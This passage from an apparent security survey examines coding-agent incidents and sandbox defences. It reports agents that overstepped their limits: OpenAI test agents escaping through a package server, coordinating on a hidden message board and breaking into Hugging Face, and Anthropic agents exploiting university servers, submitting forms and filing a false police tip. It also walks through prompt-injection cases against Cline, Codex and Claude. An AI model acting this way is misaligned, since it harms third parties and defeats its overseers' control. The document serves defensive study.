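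The confirmed harm is therefore the installation of a legitimate program that developers did not want. The Next Web reports in *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* that it reached roughly 4,000 developer systems, though this figure may come from download counts, which include repeat downloads. But Khan writes in *Clinejection* that for about seven weeks anyone with a GitHub account could have sent malware to millions of developers through Cline's editor extension. Cline checked every release from that period and found no other unauthorised version.

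The Next Web states as fact that an injected issue title let the attackers steal the token. Cline's own account is less definite. In it, Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done, but doesn't publish the issue or any log of Claude acting on it. Khan says in an update, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that he did not conduct overt testing on Cline. Still, he found signs of compromise in the nightly jobs, and someone clearly had the token, so the attackers probably got it through the agent.

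Another attempt that month failed because the model refused. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes an automated account of the same name that attacked at least seven public projects. In one, it submitted a pull request that replaced the project's instructions for Claude with instructions to alter a file and post a false approval. The project let any GitHub user trigger Claude's review and gave the review job permission to change the code, but Claude recognised the injection in both attempts and warned the maintainers.

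The project also limited Claude to a few commands for reading and commenting. Sharma credits this limit with providing a second layer of protection. It would have stopped the change to the file but not the false approval, because posting comments was Claude's job.

Microsoft (2026) observed other injection attempts in public repositories that use agents from several vendors. In one, an issue disguised as a feature request got an agent to add hidden code to a documentation page and propose the change for merging. If anyone had merged it, the code could have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft reports no victims and believes the attacker was using the repository, a copy of a larger project, for practice.

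### Cases from the second half of 2026

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported finding an instruction file aimed at Codex on a customer's computer. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains that the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but told the agent to install a malicious npm package. Codex follows such files only in trusted folders, which include the Downloads folder once the user has worked there. Forever's software stopped the package before it was installed, so the report documents no theft.

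Nobody knows how the file got there. The researchers point out that a website can save a file in the Downloads folder without a click, so being in that folder is a poor reason to trust a file. In their tests, which usually substituted a harmless program, Codex ran the specified program in more than 90% of attempts. They also wrote a different file for Claude Code, only as a demonstration, which led it to send them the user's login token about half the time. Forever sells protection against such attacks, but the file on its customer's machine is evidence that attackers are trying them.

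A week later, on 29 October, Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered version of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. This incident received more attention, although the attacker did not use an agent. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the extension's code ran as soon as the editor loaded it, sent details of the machine to the attacker, and tried to set up remote access. Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected.

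*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) adds that the remote access failed on most Macs and Windows machines because turning on the necessary service requires administrator rights. As of 2 November, neither company had explained how the attacker published under Anthropic's verified account. An Anthropic employee said the company's systems had not been compromised. The case belongs with supply-chain attacks on developer tools rather than in this section. The July break-in at Hugging Face also falls outside this section, because no outsider steered OpenAI's agents.

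### What ordinary malware could have done without an agent

Arguably, the agents in these incidents hardly mattered, because code that runs under a developer's account can already read the developer's files and send them away. The tampered Claude Code extension and a worm found in October 2026 support this view. The worm was hidden in a package from Tensorlake, a company that runs AI agents in isolated environments. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the worm tried to harvest credentials from files, browsers and build systems, and to spread through any publishing accounts it found. It ran during installation, outside Tensorlake's sandbox, and needed no agent.

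The argument is strong where the attacker's code was already running, and much weaker where the attacker had only text.

| Incident | What the attacker had before the agent acted | What the agent added, or was meant to add |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Code in the extension, which failed to run | Choosing and running destructive commands |
| Nx | A script running as the developer | Help with searching for secrets |
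| Trivy extension | Code running as the developer | Most of the search and the upload |
| Cline | The ability to open an issue | A way to run commands, if the likely route is right |
| Codex instruction file | A text file in the Downloads folder | Installing the malicious package |

In the Nx attack, most of the harm would probably have occurred without AI tools. The script could search for well-known types of credentials by itself, and the later exposure of private repositories required only stolen GitHub tokens. An agent can still help an attacker who already has code on the machine. It may find secrets in places the attacker did not think of, as Liu and colleagues saw when one agent adapted its search to the machine, and it spares the attacker from writing separate search code for each system. But the agent has to be installed and logged in, and it may refuse the request.

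An agent like the one Cline used is only one of several ways for attackers to run commands, because ordinary flaws in automated jobs often turn text into commands too. At Nx, a pull request title was enough, and hackerbot-claw ran code in several projects without fooling any model. A programmer can fix the Nx flaw by passing the title to the shell as plain data, but David C's argument about prompt injection implies that Cline had no equally dependable way to pass an issue to Claude. Cline removed the job and decided that any future version would have no shell.

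The instruction file for Codex is the clearest example of what agents add to an attack, because the file would have done nothing without an agent. Operating systems warn users before they run a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file.

Some attacks use an agent's harness without involving the model. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes Miasma, a worm from June 2026 that put its launcher in settings files for Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, so that opening an infected project could run the worm. Donenfeld and Vanunu had already demonstrated this danger with Claude Code's hooks. Miasma also used package managers' settings in the same way, so coding agents only gave it more places to start from.

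Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* notes that the strategy is older than these products. In the 2020 SolarWinds breach, one trusted update gave attackers a route to thousands of customers. Removing agents from developers' machines would not prevent attacks through trusted updates, though it would close the route the attacker probably used at Cline.

### Why incident reports undercount and mislead

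The Nx attackers uploaded stolen data to public repositories that anyone could count, but most thefts are less visible. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* describes a package that gave Codex a web interface, worked as advertised, and stole its users' login tokens for about a month. The malicious npm campaign behind the Codex instruction file went unnoticed for about two years, according to Forever. Neither theft needed an agent, but an agent that copied a key during a normal session could be just as hard to notice.

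Even after a victim discovers an attack, the records may not show what happened. The flaw that exposed Trivy's token had existed since October 2025, but the project's maintainers checked downloads on their own site only as far back as December. The attacker also deleted the old releases from GitHub, so nobody can verify those copies. CyberInsider reports that the attacker in the Amazon Q case claimed to have gained access through a pull request, but that a search of GitHub's logs found no trace of it.

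Companies also have reasons to say little about such incidents. In its first bulletin on Amazon Q, dated 23 July 2025, AWS said someone had attempted an unapproved change. In an update two days later, it acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out to users. According to CyberInsider, Amazon said nothing publicly about the release until the news site 404 Media reported on it.

Publicity, by contrast, exaggerates the problem, because an attack involving AI makes a better story than a badly configured token. In an account of hackerbot-claw, Sharma announces an era in which "AI agents attack other AI agents", but only one of the seven attacks described targeted an agent, and it failed. The account also gives two totals for the projects in which the attacker ran code, at least four and at least six, and advertises StepSecurity's own product between its descriptions of the attacks.

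Some claims have little evidence beyond the victim's word. In CodingEagles' *Post-mortem* (2026), a software team says that a malicious package injected instructions into its coding agent and spread harmful code to more than eight projects. That would be a more serious hijacking than the Cline incident, in which the added program was harmless. But the malware could also have spread without the agent, so confirming the claim would require logs showing which program made the changes.

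These reports are good evidence that attackers now try to use other people's agents, and that developers sometimes give those agents far too much access. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because a count would miss successful thefts that nobody noticed but include failures like Amazon Q's that made the news.

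## Incidents without an outside attacker

An agent can also do serious damage without an outside attacker. The risk formula starts with the chance that a session contains an injection, but an agent can choose a harmful action without one. Whether that action succeeds then depends only on the boundary.

The largest known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an internal research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to have no contact with the internet or with one another, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report the following month explaining how they got out.

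### The package server

OpenAI ran each agent in a container with a shell, Python and a way to install packages, and it controlled the container's network access separately. This was difficult because most software depends on packages of code that other people have published, and the public package libraries are on the internet. OpenAI therefore set up a package server inside its own research network, running JFrog's Artifactory. The containers asked this server for packages, and the server fetched them from outside. Many of the runs used the same login for it.

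This kept the containers off the internet, but it gave every agent access to a server that could contact the internet. If an agent could get the server to fetch something other than a package, the server would become a confused deputy, much like the Docker service in the audits. Because the runs shared one server, an agent could also leave a file there for another agent to find.

Agents discovered both possibilities in May, during training. On 8 May, one was given a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it referred to files on Google Drive and the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to make the package server contact the outside world. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent that was missing a protein database left a note there asking any other agent to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their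 own, until the server worked as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden connections at around the same time, but agents were still making such connections in June.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw in how the server renewed access tokens to turn the shared login into an administrator's. They created a permanent account and installed add-ons that ran commands on the server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents kept their access for another week, until they overloaded the server on 4 July.

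Responders only then found the administrator account. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, stopped giving new runs the shared login, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. But the incident response leaders did not realise how much the agents were communicating, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The rebuilt server could still contact the internet, and it had a second flaw that nobody knew about. An agent got through the new server shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after it went online.

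### The break-in at Hugging Face

Later that day, agents set up a new message board on the server. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents communicated this way and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine that held its container and tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, but they did not cover the package server OpenAI had provided, and the agent reached the internet through it.

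The agents went to Hugging Face because they guessed that it held material related to their tasks. They collected logins that its users had accidentally made public, including 14 in one dataset. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's processing servers to reveal their credentials, and later that day another dataset made the servers run commands. The servers treated datasets from strangers as data, but some of the software that loaded them could also run code. Within 13 hours of first running code there, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

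Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of agents, though the company did not know whose they were. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets, closed the two routes by which datasets could run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the logs because they contained real attack commands, so the investigators had to use an open-weight model on their own servers.

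OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned its own systems. Agents had used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take over its host machine, a skill that SandboxEscapeBench measures. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack. This was twelve days after the agents first connected through the rebuilt server.

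### What the missing controls would have stopped

| Missing or weak control | What it would probably have stopped |
|---|---|
| Separation between runs on the package server | Agents sharing stolen credentials and working attacks |
| A firewall around the server that allowed only known package libraries | Most routes to the internet, whichever flaw the agents found in the server |
| Stopping the run after the alert of 27 June | The week of administrator access that followed |
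| A patched kernel | The takeover of an OpenAI machine on 19 July, but not the Hugging Face break-in |
| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | The Hugging Face break-in, if somebody had acted on the alert |
| Tighter limits on Hugging Face's processing servers | The spread from those servers to other systems |

The firewall would probably have helped most, because no one would have needed to know the server's flaws in advance. The repairs in early July fixed one flaw but left the server connected to the outside. Separate logins alone would not have been enough, since the agents built their second message board after OpenAI had withdrawn the shared login.

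OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Earlier detection helps only if the people who receive an alert are prepared to interrupt the work, and staff had already received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

The agents also ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. A classifier that blocks hacking requests was off because the test was meant to measure hacking, and the agents lacked the product's standing instructions and reviewing agent. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the Codex harness and its instructions cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. The same reduction would have left fewer than seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack. So few agents might never have formed a group, though even one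 can do a lot of damage once it can get out of the sandbox.

OpenAI also ran Codex's reviewing agent on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In Codex, however, the reviewer examines only actions that need extra permission, so a request to an approved package server might never have reached it.

OpenAI had good reason to turn off the classifier, since a test of hacking skill is useless if the model refuses to hack. That reason does not apply to a control that checks only whether the agent stays inside the test environment, because such a control would not interfere with the intended task. Turning off the model's safeguards also made the test environment's boundary more important, but OpenAI had not strengthened it.

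### Why the agents kept looking for a way out

Many agents had tasks they could not finish. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to cooperate with other agents, which helps on long projects.

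Training had also rewarded some of the behaviour directly. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the website didn't let it set one. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time. It received the reward for completing the task. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

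Training can also teach an agent which obstacles it may work around, but the instructions have to specify them or the agent has to infer them. In the Anthropic tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, newer models crossed the boundary far less often than older ones, so training can evidently help a lot. But training is a poor substitute for a secure sandbox when thousands of agents are working for days on impossible tasks.

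### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outgoing connections from its research containers, put every research agent in a small virtual machine, and cut off the package server, which it later removed from this environment. On 25 July, it stopped all use of the research model.

In August, OpenAI described a more permanent design. High-risk agents run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole group of machines. These agents are not allowed to reach the internet, even through another service, except one that supplies stored copies of web content for specific jobs. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services its agents use. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement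 learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, while it strengthened its safeguards.

The rule about other services matters more than the virtual machines, because the agent that took over its virtual machine on 9 July still needed the package server to get out. But the rule has a drawback, because agents used that server to install the packages their work requires.

OpenAI also now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The staff on duty on 27 June apparently needed a reason to stop the run, but under this rule they would have been expected to pause it unless they could show the alert was false.

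### Anthropic's agents on real websites

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. By September, Anthropic was describing four incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python packages. Another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

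No boundary separated these models from their targets, and they may have believed the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that a review of its recent tests found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox to reach outside systems. Models had exploited several configuration mistakes, but without compromising anything outside. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

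On 9 October, Anthropic reported further cases, in which its agents had used real websites in ways nobody intended. Anthropic attributes most of them to the agents' persistence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. When a university's online analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there to finish its calculations. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after losing access to the practice copy. Mythos 5 obtained public data from a state agency without paying the required fee.

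One of the cases involved no obstacle. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model filled in the police tip form and wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the police received the tip on 18 July and that their system marked it as spam. The instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not cover submitting forms.

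Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic told the public these cases had "minimal real-world impact". That description seems fair for the harm known so far, and none of the cases approaches the scale of the Hugging Face attack. But running commands on a stranger's server through a software flaw is the same kind of act. Anthropic also didn't find the false tip until 28 September, and the Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

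A sandbox around the agent's computer would have prevented few of the October cases, because the agents had permission to use the web. Anthropic's earlier problem with uploads from Cowork was similar, because access to a website included everything the site allowed visitors to do. Anthropic has now moved some tests to offline copies of websites, heavily restricted its web-fetching tool, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These measures protect other people's websites but make it harder to test how an agent behaves on the real web.

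### Mistakes in everyday use

For most users, the more likely incident is an agent deleting or overwriting something during ordinary work. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing harm.

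Among the reports of harm and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwritten or altered files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. Another agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell expands that character into the path of the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that folder instead.

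The model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports. It took a wrong action in 130 of them, while prompt injection played a part in only 21. These counts suggest that an agent's mistakes are a greater danger to users than attackers are, though attacks are probably undercounted because a stolen token is much easier to miss than a deleted folder. We also can't tell from the reports how often mistakes happen, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Cursor for 37, but this may reflect how many people use each product and where they report problems more than how safe the products are.

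About 42% of the harm reached beyond the project folder, where a sandbox limited to the workspace could have blocked much of it. The rest happened inside the project, where the agent needs permission to write. Sandboxes contributed to 41 reports, either by failing to protect files inside the boundary or by blocking legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests to rerun blocked commands led some users to turn the sandbox off.

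### How often agents exceed a harmless request

To measure how often agents overstep, researchers have to count successful sessions too. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks with a tempting but unauthorised action nearby. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some obvious rubbish and an old settings file with the only copy of the project's production passwords. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. A test that checked only whether the agent had tidied the folder would also pass an agent that deleted the passwords.

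Rashidi cites this study for out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1%, but that figure is not the maximum. It comes from a smaller experiment with 76 pairs of tasks, in which Claude Code ran the model GLM-4.6. The agent never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the tasks when the researchers removed only that statement. Rates ranged more widely in the main benchmark of 500 tasks.

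| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model, Sonnet 4.6, overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks, so its caution does not seem to have hurt its performance much. But the researchers excluded OpenHands runs that timed out, which may make it look better than it is on both measures.

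These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work. Every task contained a trap, and the researchers had turned the permission checks off. The automatic scoring was also too strict. A person reviewed 50 of the runs and found that about a quarter of those the scoring had flagged were acceptable, all in one type of task.

A second benchmark from largely the same group casts doubt on the ranking of the products. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents with five models, and the agents overstepped in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. This rate doesn't represent ordinary use either, because the software was designed to choose more of the tasks that had already caused trouble and to add wording that nudged the agent to do too much. OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first study, but with the model GLM-5 it had the highest rate of any combination in this one, 57.2%. The models,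 tasks and scoring all differed, so neither study can identify the safest product. In both, the harness affected the result more than the model did.

Stating the limits in every request worked well in the small experiment, but it reduced overstepping by only 2.6 percentage points for the same agent and model on the main benchmark, where other features of the tasks also varied. Zhong and colleagues also found 38 reports in which an agent had ignored an explicit instruction, and 28 in which the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's context during a long session.

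Permission rules are more dependable than instructions, but they work less well in cases like the password file. The file was in the folder the user had asked the agent to tidy, and deleting files was part of the job. None of the access-control research that Rashidi surveyed deals with harmless requests that an agent takes too far. A rule could have protected the file if someone had listed it, but a user who remembered that it held the only copy of the passwords would probably have moved it first.

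## Tests of defences and their cost to automation

A list of dangerous files does not protect the files its author forgot, so newer advice tends to start by blocking whatever a task does not need. NVIDIA's AI Red Team attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Its *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* sorts nine controls by priority.

| Priority | Control |
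|---|---|
| Required | Block network connections except to known destinations |
| Required | Block writing outside the workspace |
| Required | Block writing to configuration files, wherever they are |
| Recommended | Block reading outside the workspace |
| Recommended | Sandbox the whole editor, including hooks and MCP servers |
| Recommended | Give the sandbox its own kernel |
| Recommended | Ask the user again each time an action would break the isolation |
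| Recommended | Supply secrets without sharing them with the agent |
| Recommended | Clear out sandboxes so that code and secrets don't pile up |

NVIDIA wants the operating system, not the harness, to enforce these limits. It suggests a company-wide denylist, which no user can override, for the most sensitive files. The agent could work freely in the workspace, apart from configuration files. An allowlist would cover specific exceptions, such as one key that a tool has to read, and the agent would have to ask permission for everything else.

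The team based this order on experience, not measurement. The rank of read restrictions is debatable, since an agent that can read the whole disk can find the user's keys. Leaving read restrictions optional is safe only if the controls on outbound network traffic work, and the audits found several network filters that didn't.

### Switching one control on and off

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested individual controls in six harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They wrote 23 programming tasks and planted misleading instructions or malicious resources in each. All six harnesses used the same model, GLM-5.2, and the 2,500 runs included ten of each combination. Automatic checks recorded how much of the user's task the agent completed and how many of the attacker's intended effects occurred.

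| Control | Fall in attack effects (percentage points) | Change in completed work (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Second model reviews requests, instead of automatic approval | 66.4 | −18.3 |
| Network closed | 56.3 | −24.5 |
| File access limited to certain paths | 48.1 | +0.3 |
| Command allowlist | 48.1 | −1.5 |
| Command denylist | 40.4 | +5.2 |
| Folder marked as untrusted | 35.0 | −20.0 |
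| Limits on MCP tools | 28.1 | +0.5 |
| Read-only mode | 7.5 | −34.0 |

The rows don't rank the controls, because each control had its own two to four tasks. Read-only mode, for example, had little room to improve on a rate of 8.3%. The whole loss from marking folders as untrusted came from Gemini CLI, which would not start in them. Completed work rose under the denylist partly because some attacks had spoiled the files the user wanted.

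The attacks were also fixed in advance. This makes the denylist in particular look more effective than it would be against a real attacker, who could look for the gaps that Chen and Lin found in most users' denylists.

### File limits and protected settings

Deny-by-default file rules name the folders an agent may use and refuse all others, so nobody has to guess which files are dangerous. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, path limits did not reduce the amount of work completed. Deny-by-default rules would also have blocked much of the accidental damage that Zhong and colleagues found outside project folders. Most of the burden falls on whoever writes the rules, because builds fail until the list includes every folder they need. The rules don't protect files inside the workspace.

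Some of those files need separate protection, because a hook or an editor task can start a program on the host. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, reports that Codex keeps three settings folders read-only even inside a writable workspace. One of them holds Git's records, so the agent needs extra access to commit its work. NVIDIA is stricter and would let only the user edit configuration files, by hand. This restriction causes little inconvenience for hooks, which rarely change, but it prevents an agent from maintaining build settings.

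*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that depends on writable settings. A message made OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent, save harmful instructions in its own instruction file, run a command at its next start, and pass the message to other agents. The researchers tried nine versions on four models, five times each.

| Defence | Instructions saved | Command ran | Message passed on |
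|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Short command allowlist, or no shell | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Container sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist, which contained six harmless commands, shares a row with the disabled shell because both blocked every command the attack used. Neither stopped the agent from saving the instructions, because OpenClaw writes files through a separate tool. An infected agent therefore kept infecting others, and it could have run the command as soon as somebody restored the shell.

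Written rules were less effective than the container. The most specific set, which barred the agent from ever changing its own files at a stranger's request, lowered the share of fully successful attacks from 65% to 37%.

### A machine to throw away

The container scored zero because it kept all changes in a temporary copy and discarded them when the session ended. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design guaranteed this result. The trials confirm that the setting works as intended, but they don't cover an attacker who steals data during the session or breaks out of the container. The researchers also did not measure how much this setting limits automation. An assistant that keeps useful notes in the same files would lose them when the session ended.

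A virtual machine with a disposable workspace applies the same idea with a separate kernel. The agent works on a copy of the project and returns its changes, and the harness then deletes the machine. A planted task file can't affect the host unless somebody copies it out. However, *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) points out that nothing inside the machine separates one part of the agent's work from another, so a poisoned package can still alter the code.

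The same paper puts the start-up delay of a small virtual machine at 150 to 450 milliseconds, which hardly matters in a task that takes an hour. Early research on isolating agents reported a more noticeable delay. *IsolateGPT* (2024) isolated the apps connected to a language model from one another, and the overhead was 30% for about three-quarters of the test queries. The overhead grew with the number of apps involved. The measurements excluded the time people take to answer permission requests, because the test system granted permission automatically.

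Preparing a sandbox is now a bigger burden than the slowdown from using one. A new machine lacks the developer's tools, logins and downloaded packages, so somebody has to supply the ones the task needs. This may be one reason so few people use sandboxes. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub. None turned on the sandbox, and three restricted commands. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but even Anthropic sandboxes only some of its internal agents, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

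### Network limits and keys the agent never holds

In the test by Zhu and colleagues, closing the network reduced attack effects from 57.1% to 0.8%. With the network closed, the agents failed 162 more checks, 161 of them on steps that needed the network. Work on local code was almost unaffected. This defence is therefore practical only for jobs that don't need the network.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a compromise in which sandboxes have no outside access by default, and tasks that need it go through an inspecting proxy after approval. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on healthcare agents, gives each type of agent its own list of allowed destinations. Somebody has to maintain these lists, because services change their IP addresses and developers need temporary exceptions. The network itself also has to enforce them. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) warns that proxy settings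 alone don't contain a model, since the model can change them.

An approved destination can still receive the wrong data. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested an agent that had to upload a status report while an injected instruction told it to include a secret, using 410 runs in two sets. A strict sandbox prevented all observed harm, but the scores for harmless work fell to 6 out of 8 in one set and 12 out of 24 in the other. When a program on the host sent approved requests for the agent, both the uploads and the thefts succeeded again. A filter that searched for lines from the secret file preserved all the harmless work, but two attacks got past it.

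Keeping secrets out of the sandbox avoids much of this problem. An audit of the agents in *Caging the Agents* found 12 keys in a shell's start-up file. A separate container now adds the keys to outgoing requests, as the proxy in Docker Sandboxes does. The agent can still use a key for anything the proxy allows, so each key should permit only what the task needs. This setup limits automation little once the proxy works, though every new service must be set up separately.

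### Changes that can be undone

Zhong and colleagues designed a filesystem, YoloFS, for the kind of mistakes they had catalogued. Commands run without a prompt, but their changes go to a staging area, where the user can accept or discard them. YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect what it has done and return to an earlier state. Users refine the access rules as the agent works instead of writing them all in advance.

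Staging works well against accidents. If an agent deletes the only copy of a password file, the deletion happens only in the staging area. Staging should also keep the editor from reading a planted task file until the user accepts the changes. But restoring a snapshot can't retrieve a key that has left the machine or undo a change to a production database.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle, at least in research systems. Rashidi describes one, DeltaBox, that saves and restores an agent's state in milliseconds by recording only what has changed. The remaining obstacle is the user's attention, because a hundred staged changes take time to read. Neither project shows how often people would notice a harmful change among them.

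### Checks before each action

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for single shell commands. It first undoes common ways of disguising a command, then scores the command's structure, the program it starts, the files it touches and its resemblance to known attacks. A language model decides only the unclear cases, which made up 23 of the 549 commands in the main test.

CARE caught 75.91% of the 220 dangerous commands, missing about one in four, and blocked 0.91% of the 329 harmless ones. It took 2.32 milliseconds on average. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 85.64%. CARE had almost no effect on automation in a separate test of 300 everyday tasks, where the model solved 57.00% with it and 57.33% without it.

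The researchers also had a model write 600 commands for malicious requests and ran them in a container. With the version of CARE that uses no language model, 37.33% of the attacks still succeeded. CARE receives one command at a time, without the conversation, so it handles `npm test` the same way whatever the tests contain. Its designers present it as an addition to a sandbox.

Fixed rules work better on actions with a few well-defined parts. In the Open Agent Passport, a specification for such rules, a signed file lists what an agent may do and within what limits, and a program checks every tool call against it. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports that a strict policy cut attackers' success from 74.6% to 0% in a public contest to talk a banking agent into transferring money. Contestants succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts at the easiest level and in none of 879 at the hardest. In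 a separate speed test, the typical delay was 53 milliseconds.

That comparison greatly exaggerates the benefit. The easiest level allowed payments to anybody and the hardest allowed none, so an agent at the hardest level could not have done any useful banking either. Contestants also chose their own levels. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the passport.

Uchibeke's follow-up, *APort Vault* (2026), is a fairer test. It replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest on 14 models, with and without the check. At the three levels that allowed payments only to certain recipients, the models alone made forbidden transfers in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check they made none in 69,297 runs, while 25,370 runs still included a successful payment. The rate of forbidden transfers fell only from 0.18% to zero, but the study shows much more convincingly that an exact rule can prevent them without stopping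 all payments. It did not include harmless requests, so it can't show how many of those the check would block.

Uchibeke notes that this is not evidence about code execution. A rule can check a payment's recipient and amount, but a shell command can start a program that does almost anything. A check also needs protection from the agent it supervises. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the file checks ran with the same privileges as the part that handles untrusted input, so an attacker who takes over that part may be able to bypass the checks.

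### What several limits cost together

In *Permission Denied* (2026), Davidovich, Amar and colleagues combined several limits and measured how much they hindered automation, but not how much they improved security. They work at Accomplish AI, the company that disclosed SharedRoot. They ran 12 models in coding harnesses on 89 terminal tasks, three times each. The strictest setting allowed connections only to a fixed list of 205 developer sites and the harness vendor's own sites, made most of the disk read-only and removed all administrator privileges.

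Every model's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost. The agents rarely gave up early. When they could not install a tool, they often built it from source, which used up time and money.

Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest rules. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing only the administrator account lowered it to 66.9%, so the remaining limits reduced success by less than two further points. Developers whose agents already run without administrator rights might lose little by adopting the strictest rules.

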